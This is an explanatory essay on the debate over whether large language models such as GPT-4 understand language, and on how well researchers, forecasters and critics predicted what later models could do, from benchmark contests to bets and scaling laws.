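Two people can read the same reply from GPT-4, agree that it is correct, and still disagree about whether the model understood the question. If they use the word "understand" differently, no experiment will settle the dispute. But most people who argued about understanding in 2023 also made claims about what the models could or could not do, and some of those claims have since been tested against later models.

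Researchers already disagreed about this before ChatGPT was released. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops software for handling language, in May and June 2022. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". When the model could also learn from images and other data, 67% agreed.

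Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined because some respondents would have rejected any definition they chose. They told respondents to use the word as each thought the field should. Many would have preferred a definition, but no more than 5% called any of these questions ill-posed. The statement also covered possible models, not just existing ones, so a researcher could agree with it and still deny that GPT-4 understood anything.

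The near-even split partly reflects who answered. The published results cover 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey. These 327 had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues, and they were about 5% of everyone eligible. Among them, 61% of those in the United States agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% of those in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. If they had made up 35% of the respondents too, and agreement within each group had stayed the same, overall agreement would have been around 45%. Researchers on both continents read the same papers, so the 30-point gap may have more to do with what they mean by "understand" than with what they know about the models.

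Only 36% thought that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. So at least about 15% believed that a text-only model could understand language but that no text-only test could measure that understanding. For them, exam results like GPT-4's could not settle whether a model understood language.

### Intelligence as a list of abilities

Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave the best-known favourable account of GPT-4 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), after working with an early version of the model before its release. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists, which describes it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. They used "artificial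 general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system with these abilities at or above the human level, and concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early but still incomplete version of an AGI system. Whether a model meets this definition depends only on what the model can do, because the definition doesn't require a body, feelings or intentions.

The standard benchmarks might have been in GPT-4's training data, so Bubeck and colleagues mostly made up their own tasks and asked follow-up questions, more as a psychologist would. In one task, GPT-4 had to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers in a poem where every line rhymes. The proof is in many textbooks, but a rhyming version is much less likely to have been in the training data. In another, it drew a crude but recognisable unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing drawings in code. The researchers then altered the code,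 removed the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did in the right place. This suggests that it could identify which part of the code drew the head, although the version they tested worked only with text.

Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal, and outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version of GPT-4. They also reported clear failures, especially in planning. GPT-4 answered 88 when asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, which is 92. On 100 random sums of this form with single-digit numbers, it was right only 58% of the time, but it made almost no mistakes once it wrote out the steps. Writing out steps helped less with a poem whose last sentence had to repeat the words of the first in reverse order. GPT-4 began with an ordinary sentence that made no sense when reversed, when it needed an opening that worked in both directions. Bubeck and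 colleagues blamed the way the model produces text one token at a time, without going back, which also explains why GPT-4 stated that 237 was prime before checking.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" used a group of psychologists' definition of intelligence, which includes planning, and reported that GPT-4 planned poorly. By that definition GPT-4 lacked part of general intelligence, so a critic could accept every observation in the paper and still reject the word "sparks".

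### Form without meaning

The main argument against understanding came from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, three years before GPT-4. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between a form and what someone uses it to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair of an expression and an intent that it can evoke. "Open the window!", for example, is paired with the speaker's wish that someone open a particular window. Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the intent behind it. They use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict text, so its training data include expressions but not intents. They conclude that these data don't contain enough information for the model to learn the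 relation M.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", since B often said that about similar messages. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks. Bender and Koller gave a version of A's question to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

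The argument contains a definition and a prediction. According to *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), the definition alone implies that systems that handle only form do not understand meaning. The prediction is that such a system's lack of understanding will eventually show. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, describes this as the claim that harder questions would necessarily reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding was. Someone who accepted the definition but doubted the prediction would expect a model to always answer such questions well without understanding anything.

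Whether the prediction holds depends on how much can be learned about the world from text. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that a language model could in principle learn to understand language from text as well as a person does. Some later evidence supports this. Models represent words and images as lists of numbers called embeddings. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews findings that a language model's word embeddings can be matched with a vision model's image embeddings accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept. So text alone carries a lot of information about how visible things relate to one another. The octopus would still need some way of seeing to pick out a coconut, but it could build on what it had already learned from text.

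GPT-4 was also not quite a language model in Bender and Koller's sense. OpenAI had trained it further on people's rankings of its replies, which contain some information about what users wanted, and it could accept images as input. A defender of their argument could reply that the rankings only place some texts above others.

Bender was also one of four researchers who objected in spring 2023 to how people talked about the models. In a 2021 paper, she, Timnit Gebru and others had described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together according to probabilities without reference to meaning. In March 2023, more than 2,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter's talk of "powerful digital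 minds" led people to trust the outputs uncritically and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them. This objection to the wording would apply even to a system that made no mistakes.

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) denied on different grounds that chatbots understand. They called the chatbots "marvels of machine learning", Fortune reported, but argued that these systems could not explain anything. In their view, people can rationally consider only certain kinds of explanation, whereas a machine-learning system can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round. They concluded that such systems cannot balance creativity with constraint, so they either produce truths and falsehoods alike or give noncommittal answers.

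The flat-earth example is not very convincing, since people have also learned both that the earth is flat and that it is round. It would be fairer to give people and models the same evidence and see which reject the worse explanation. The essay's further claim, that the systems are linguistically incompetent, is easier to test.

### Good at language, uneven at thought

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) argued in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that much of the debate confused language with thought. Enthusiasts assumed that a system producing fluent text could think, while some critics assumed that a system that reasoned badly could reveal nothing about human language. Mahowald and colleagues proposed judging two abilities separately. Formal linguistic competence is getting the language itself right, including grammar and which words fit together. Functional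 linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and some grasp of what other people think.

They based the distinction on evidence from the human brain. Brain scans show that the areas that process language respond when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or follow a computer program. Some people who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still play chess and do sums. The scans alone show only that different areas are active, but the stroke patients show that people can reason without the language areas.

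The models did very well on formal ability. In "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is much closer. Language models usually get this right, even in nonsense sentences that they can't have memorised. On BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences of which only one is grammatical, a small model trained on roughly as much language as a child might encounter scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. These results are strong evidence that the models are linguistically competent, and they contradict an older claim that no system could learn such grammar from the statistics of text alone. Mahowald and colleagues limit their conclusion to English, because there is much less evidence for languages with little written text.

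The models' functional ability was patchy. They could use the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly, but when told that the syntax had improved, they might not conclude that the semantics had too. Some models also wrote sentences like "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Mahowald and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words gives a model formal ability but not necessarily functional ability. They did not rule out functional ability, but thought developers would probably need to add other training, tools or specialised parts to achieve it.

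The paper's evidence from the brain supports the distinction between language and reasoning better than it supports this advice. People use separate brain systems for the two, but the paper acknowledges that a computer program might do both in some other way. The distinction is useful even without the brain evidence, because it explains how one person could call GPT-4's language masterly, another could call its thinking unreliable, and both could be right.

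### Understanding of another kind

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) warned against relying on tests designed for people. BERT, an earlier language model, reached nearly human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. It had to choose which of two statements supported an argument, such as the argument that felons should be allowed to vote. Another research group found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When researchers changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

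A much larger model can pick up patterns that no person would notice, so Mitchell and Krakauer thought any test of understanding might contain such clues. They describe human understanding instead as the use of concepts, compact mental models of cause and effect. In their comparison from astronomy, Ptolemy could predict where the planets would appear by adding circles upon circles, but Newton explained their motion with a short account of gravity, which also applied to things Ptolemy had never considered.

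Mitchell and Krakauer's paper leaves open whether language models form anything like human concepts. It also raises the possibility that an enormous store of correlations could serve the same purpose, and suggests that this might count as a new, nonhuman form of understanding. One example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is extremely accurate but works in a way that seems alien to people. Mitchell and Krakauer expected systems of this kind to do best where there is a lot of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is scarce but causes are clear.

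This position makes the dispute less of a contest and encourages researchers to study how a system succeeds and where it fails. But calling the alien kind "understanding" is still a choice. Someone who insists that understanding requires concepts could accept everything Mitchell and Krakauer report about AlphaFold and say that it predicts without understanding.

### Judging people and models by the same standard

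To conclude from a wrong answer that a model does not understand, one has to know why the answer was wrong. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied a distinction from linguistics to this problem. Competence is the knowledge inside a system, and performance is what the system does when it has to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". Competence is close to what people mean by a model's capability, but it refers to the knowledge that explains success rather than the success itself.

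Psychologists have long had to distinguish lacking an ability from being unable to show it. Babies drop their toys as though they did not know that things fall, yet they stare longer at an object that seems to float without support, as if surprised. They apparently know something about falling but can't control their hands well enough to show it. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence that he lacked the ability itself. Firestone, who wrote mainly about image recognition, recommended the same kind of "species-fair" comparison for machines.

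In 2023 and 2024, several researchers complained that people were applying the distinction between knowledge and test performance unfairly to language models. A student who cheats can pass without knowing the subject, and an anxious one can fail despite knowing it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) observes that psychologists consider both possibilities when they test people, but that researchers testing language models look for tricks behind successes and usually take failures at face value. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the related mistake of comparing a model with an idealised person who never makes errors. When researchers re-examined some of GPT-2's grammatical errors, for example, they found that people had trouble with the same sentences.

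People and models may also be tested under different conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people in an experiment may get instructions and practice questions while the model gets neither. A model's reply to a prompt also may not show everything the model knows. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to text, while its answers to prompts are performance. A model may assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair and still answer wrongly when asked which one is grammatical.

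These complaints are fair, but without a further test they would excuse any failure. Firestone's examples suggest that a defender of the model should name the obstacle, remove it and see whether the model then succeeds. GPT-4 passes this test on 237, because it found the factors as soon as someone asked it to check. Blocksworld with disguised names is more like the chimpanzee's case, because GPT-4 still usually failed when it had both the rules and feedback on its mistakes.

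Addition in base 9 is harder to judge, because GPT-4 did well only after it had seen worked examples. The examples may have helped it use a competence it already had, or they may have taught it the method on the spot, and we can't tell which from the score.

### What changed Hofstadter's mind

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind more publicly than most experts. In a June 2022 essay in The Economist, he described questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. It also gave a world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about.

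The questions exposed a real weakness, since a person would have objected to them. But the results also depended on the prompt and the model. A reader who later tried some of the questions on GPT-4 reported that it answered correctly, and remembered that GPT-3 could too with a better prompt.

In a podcast interview released in June 2023, Hofstadter said that AI might very soon be far more intelligent than people, and that this terrified and depressed him. When he began studying the mind around 1960, computers were so rigid that he thought anything like human intelligence was hundreds of years away. Then programs beat the best players of chess and Go, learned to translate, and began to write poetry, all much faster than he had thought possible. He described no single test that had persuaded him. He had apparently been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, so the change was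 less sudden than it looked.

He also would not have expected deep thinking to come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. Signals do travel in one direction while the model calculates each token, but the model also takes in its own earlier output, much as a person may think by writing notes and rereading them.

Hofstadter still did not trust the models. He said in the same interview that they made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. In a passage that The Decoder published around the same time, he called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience of the world beyond text as perfectly reliable authorities on it. He had changed his mind about how far the technology could go and how soon, so he could still think GPT-4 was often wrong.

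### Claims that later models tested

Bubeck and colleagues wondered whether the only real test of understanding might be to produce new knowledge, such as proofs of new theorems, which they said language models could not yet do. Language models can now do this. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof used a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s, and the result shows that no short sequence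 of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent.

These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written, since a model cannot have memorised a proof that did not exist. Mitchell and Krakauer's worry about hidden clues does not apply either, because nobody had written an answer that such clues could reveal. The results are also evidence against the idea that such systems cannot balance creativity with constraint, at least in mathematics, where a proof has to be new and obey strict rules.

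The mathematical results of the leading systems of 2026 don't show that GPT-4 understood mathematics, because those systems have much more training in reasoning and can work on a problem at length before answering. For the same reason, the results don't contradict Mahowald and colleagues, who thought that word prediction alone might not be enough. Developers did add specialised training and tools, as Mahowald and colleagues expected, but this doesn't show that a model needs the separate machinery for language and thought that people have.

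The "Sparks" paper's explanation of GPT-4's planning failures was sound, but it does not apply in the same way to later models that reason before replying. Anyone who took GPT-4's wrong answer to 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 as evidence of a permanent limit of language models was mistaken.

Bender and Koller's prediction is harder to judge. GPT-2 failed the question about the bear. GPT-4's advice on stacking objects, which also required it to connect words with things, was sensible for eggs but absurd for a marshmallow and a glass of water. Later models do far better on many practical tasks, but unlike the octopus, they also learn from images and from the results of their own actions, for example by running a program and reading the error message. Their success therefore does not show that text alone would have been enough. For the same reason, an argument about text-only systems has little bearing on the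 products people now use.

### Claims that no result can settle

Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering what a speaker intends to communicate, and the new proofs do not test for that. Both proofs come in versions for Lean, a program that checks each step by its form alone. A system could therefore prove any theorem without understanding it in Bender and Koller's sense, and a stricter test would not help. Someone who thinks understanding is the ability to reason correctly and use ideas in new cases would call the same proofs decisive evidence of it, though the two sides would agree about what the system did.

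On some accounts, understanding requires experience. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of tickling. A model can use the word correctly, but it has never felt a tickle, so on these accounts it cannot know what the word means, however much its answers improve.

The definition in the "Sparks" paper looks more measurable, but it does not specify how many of the listed abilities a system needs. GPT-4 could solve problems in many fields but was poor at planning, so "early and incomplete general intelligence" and "not general intelligence" are both reasonable descriptions of it.

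A definition still matters in practice if people draw conclusions from it. In 2023, saying that GPT-4 understood multiplication was likely to make listeners overestimate how well it could multiply five-digit numbers, while saying that it understood nothing was likely to make them doubt that it could pass a bar exam or write working code. Speakers could have avoided both problems by saying which tasks they expected GPT-4 to get right.

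## How well did experts predict what the models would be able to do?

Some people predicted which tasks future models would get right, often giving a number and a date. This is harder than Carlini's game, in which players guessed at the answers of an existing model, because forecasters must also judge how fast the technology will improve. In 2021 and 2022, most forecasters expected language models to improve far more slowly than they did, but the record since then is more mixed.

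### Two benchmarks and one paper

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Skilled forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, tested language models. MATH is a set of problems from American school mathematics contests, on which computer science students scored between 40% and 90%.

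*Language models surprised us* (Ajeya Cotra, 2023) compares the contestants' forecasts for 2022 with the results. Steinhardt's own forecasts, made a year later, were much more accurate.

| Forecast | Best score at the time | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2022 (contestants) | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH, June 2022 (contestants) | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | 68% | 82% | 86% |
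| MATH, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | 50% | 73% | 70% |

Both results for 2022 also lay far outside the range the contestants had thought likely. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but not the one on MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a forecast without that limit. Its members gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% in 2026. Steinhardt himself had expected even less progress. In 2021 he was surprised that the contestants predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, and he was not sure that his own range would have included 50%.

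Almost all of the improvement on MATH came from a single paper on Google's Minerva model, published on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. Google further trained a large language model on mathematical and technical writing, had it write out its steps, and had it attempt each problem many times. Keeping the most common answer from those attempts added almost 17 points on its own.

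If Google had published two days later, the official result would have been 7%, and the contestants' forecast of 13% would have been too high. The size of their error on that date was therefore partly luck. But they had not expected a score of 50% until about 2025, so their forecasts would have been too low even if Google had published two years later.

For his 2022 forecasts, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each would add. Hypermind's forecasters expected models to score only about 73% on MMLU in 2023. Steinhardt thought this was too low, because one existing model was best overall and Minerva was better at science, so a model combining their strengths would already score about 74%. His own reasoning had gaps too, such as forgetting that larger models would also train on more data. One of his two forecasts was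 slightly too high and the other slightly too low, but two forecasts are too few to show that he had become good at forecasting.

### What researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a later post from the research group Rethink Priorities, checks 32 of these milestones as of February 2023. The researchers' median answers implied that about nine would have been reached by then, and the post counts ten as reached.

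The post also gives the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their timing was about right on average, since they would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

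That average combines errors in opposite directions, because the researchers expected too much of game-playing and robotics and too little of language. They had given eight milestones at least an even chance of happening by early 2023. Four of these had happened, and the four that had not were winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry. Six of the 24 milestones they considered less likely had happened, including writing good Python code, transcribing speech as well as people do, and answering open-ended questions.

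AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT. This time the researchers it surveyed made worse predictions about language. According to Cotra, they expected AI to take years to write an essay for a high-school history class, or to beat an expert at answering factual questions whose answers anyone could look up. She judges that ChatGPT and GPT-4 achieved both within months.

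Not everyone would have scored the essay milestone the same way. For the Rethink Priorities post, a teacher marked a history essay that ChatGPT wrote in early 2023. It got 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not the high grade that the milestone required. The post's author later thought that GPT-4 met the requirement.

The researchers' answers depended on how the question was worded. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten. When it asked for the probability of this happening within ten years, the median was 27.5%. A forecast from such a survey may therefore differ greatly from the answer the same people would have given to an equivalent question.

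### Forecasters who had to persuade one another

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting a wide range of events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk …*, the organisers reviewed the 38 of 172 questions that events had answered. Four of those 38 were about what AI could do.

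| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four mistakes are related, though, because anyone who thought that language models were about to stop improving would have made all of them.

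The superforecasters may have done worse than the experts partly because they didn't follow the field. In the first round, around July 2022, they gave only about a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. The experts were more likely to have heard that Minerva had just scored 50%. The superforecasters raised their estimates later in the tournament, but not enough.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, members of neither group did better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. They would have been little help with MATH in 2021, when the benchmark was new and had no trend to extend.

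### Gary Marcus on GPT-4

On Christmas Day 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, made seven predictions about GPT-4, also published in CACM as *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He was sure that it would amaze people, but he also expected it to make stupid mistakes that were hard to anticipate, reason unreliably, and fluently make things up. He predicted that connecting it directly to other software would give unpredictable results, that it would not be a general intelligence, and that it would not reliably follow human values. Finally, he predicted that language models would be only part of the route to trustworthy general intelligence, and that within a decade researchers would shift from making them larger to combining them with other techniques.

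Most of the predictions about GPT-4 itself came true. It called 237 a prime number, and it often failed at familiar problems when they were changed slightly. The prediction about software is harder to judge. Companies including Khan Academy had built GPT-4 into their products by the time it came out, but updates to the model broke some programs that relied on the format of its answers. In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus called the model both amazing and a failure, because it had not solved the problems of truthfulness and reliability that he had raised a year earlier.

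His long-range prediction has partly come true. Developers have added tools and specialised training in reasoning, as he expected. He also thought that trustworthy AI would need new architectures with explicit knowledge built in, but the systems that proved famous conjectures in late 2026 are still based on language models.

Marcus's predictions about GPT-4 ruled out very little. People who expected GPT-4 to pass the bar exam and people who expected it to fail could both have agreed with all of them. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Marcus published nearly the same text with the model's name changed, as *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, and wrote that he had been right the first time. The two models differed greatly in ability, so predictions that applied equally well to both could not help anyone tell in advance how good either would be.

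Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had turned down a bet on similar terms in 2022. Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and a colleague would find many failures in its reasoning about causes, time and physical objects. Alexander replied in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that he would not take the bet because he agreed with Marcus's prediction, but he expected particular failures to disappear in the next model. In *My Bet*, he described a cycle in which critics find a task that a model fails, call the failure proof that the model lacks true intelligence, and move on to a slightly harder task when a larger model succeeds.

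Alexander was right on that narrower point. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 15 questions that GPT-3 had got wrong. Readers objected that the questions had been online for some time and might have been in GPT-4's training data. One replied that GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of reworded versions. Another pointed out that the blog posts containing the questions had printed GPT-3's wrong answers, not the right ones.

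But Marcus had also predicted that GPT-4 would solve many of the specific problems used to test earlier models. So he and Alexander expected much the same results, but disagreed about whether the new failures people kept finding showed a permanent defect.

### The least impressive thing GPT-4 would not do

In August 2022, users of the forum LessWrong tried to make riskier predictions. In the thread *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, they suggested tasks that were easy for people but that they thought GPT-4 would still fail. Several gave probabilities and came back after GPT-4's release to check them.

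| GPT-4 will not be able to | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a short piece of text | 65% | Wrong: GPT-4 reversed a whole sentence |
| Give today's date | 90%, soon lowered to 80% | Wrong: OpenAI put the date in the hidden instructions |
| Write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% | Right, in the forecaster's own judgement |
| Recognise pictures made of typed characters | 85% | Mostly right: it recognised roughly a fifth, nearly all of them simple |
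| Multiply five-digit numbers | None given | Right, until a user split the work into separate prompts |

The prediction that GPT-4 would be unable to give the date was correct for the model alone, because its weights could not contain the date, but the product could give it. The multiplication result also depended on what counted as GPT-4 doing the task, because the user's three-part prompt in effect supplied the method and GPT-4 did the arithmetic.

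The contributors were looking for tasks near the limit of GPT-4's ability, where anyone would often be wrong, so these results don't measure how well they understood language models in general. One contributor noted that the surer you are that a model will fail a task, the more impressive it is if the model succeeds. For example, it would have been safe to predict that GPT-4 could not learn a new board game as well as a person, but most people would not call that ability unimpressive.

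### A bet on an economics exam

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan marked ChatGPT's answers to his latest labour economics exam and gave it a D. He then made a bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett will choose an AI system by 30 January 2029, and Caplan will mark its answers to his six most recent exams, allowing it one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if the system gets an A on at least five exams. Otherwise, Caplan wins $500.

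Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, so AI probably would too. A reader objected that anyone who applies this rule will be right about most technologies but will miss every one that transforms the world.

GPT-4 came out two months later and scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which was an A and would have placed it fourth in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He admitted that his base rates had led him to a wrong prediction, but he did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck.

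A short calculation shows what these numbers mean. If an AI system has a probability p of getting an A on each exam, and the results are independent, the chance of at least five As in six exams is

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

Barnett would have an 11% chance of winning if AI earned the even mix of grades that Caplan had expected for 2029, and an 89% chance if it had a 90% chance of an A on each exam. So by March 2023 Caplan was in effect predicting that AI would get an A on about nine in ten of his exams by 2029.

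The answers also suggest that the exam was easier than Caplan had expected because some questions asked what a particular author had argued. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions, both of this kind, and only 3 out of 10 on a question that required basic supply and demand. Caplan at first suspected that his blog post about ChatGPT's exam had been in GPT-4's training data, but friends told him that there was no new data. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, his report on an exam from autumn 2023, makes that explanation even less likely, because GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on that exam, where 50 was enough for an A.

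GPT-4 earned almost no marks on the Rochester professor's exam, which suggests that it had not mastered undergraduate economics. If Caplan's exam had resembled that one, he would have had little reason to change his mind in 2023.

In 2022 Barnett also offered a bet against people who expected very rapid AI progress, but he conceded within a year, before he had technically lost.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable skills

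OpenAI could predict one property of GPT-4 very accurately. A model's loss is the average penalty for its predictions of the next token, the same log loss that applies to human forecasts. Loss falls as developers spend more computing on training, and OpenAI described the relationship in its technical report with the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the amount of computing and L is the loss. The constant b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing the company used, because no one can predict every word of a text with certainty.

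OpenAI estimated the three constants from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. Soon after GPT-4's training began, the company predicted the model's final loss on code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was close to the result. If b is −0.05, for example, 10,000 times as much computing multiplies the first term by 10,000^−0.05, or 0.63, so the part of the loss that training can remove falls by 37%.

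Users can infer very little from this about what a model will be able to do, since the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives to the right digit rises from 10% to 99%, its loss on those tokens falls from 2.303 to 0.010. Its average loss falls by only about 0.0002, which would hardly show on a graph even though the model has learned arithmetic.

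OpenAI did predict one skill, writing the programs in HumanEval. It took models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing and extrapolated the average logarithm of their success rates. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The method works only if the smaller models solve each problem at least occasionally, because zero has no logarithm. It can therefore predict how fast a skill will improve once the smaller models have it, but not when a new skill will appear.

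Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. In one, called hindsight neglect, a model must decide whether a bet was sensible. Someone might take a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and happen to win. The bet was still a bad one, but larger models had been more likely than smaller ones to judge such bets by their outcomes. GPT-4 reversed this trend and did very well, so extrapolating from smaller models would have wrongly predicted that it would do badly.

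The order in which models acquired skills was also hard to guess from human experience. *GPT-4 prediction*, a post from before the model's release, notes that GPT-3 became a very good translator at a smaller size than it needed to learn fairly simple arithmetic. Even releasing a model did not reveal everything it could do. Eight days after GPT-4 came out, Willison (2023) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thought neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of the model's abilities.

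### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost everything wrong, and accuracy rose sharply only in versions with about 13 billion weights or more. If many useful or dangerous abilities appeared this way, developers would get little warning of them.

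Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Most arithmetic tests give a mark only if the whole answer is correct. A model that is steadily improving at each step can then appear to make a sudden leap. If a task has ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and its chance of success on each step is independent, the results look like this:

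| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 50% to 80% still fails almost every task, but a rise from 90% to 99% takes it from completing about one task in three to completing nine in ten. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see the ability appear suddenly.

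Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-3 family. Performance at arithmetic improved smoothly with size when they measured how close each answer was to the right one instead of whether it was exactly right. They also found that small models had some ability. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will score zero on a test of 100 questions about 90% of the time, so a larger test is needed to tell it apart from a model that never succeeds. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of benchmarks appeared under one of two strict scoring methods.

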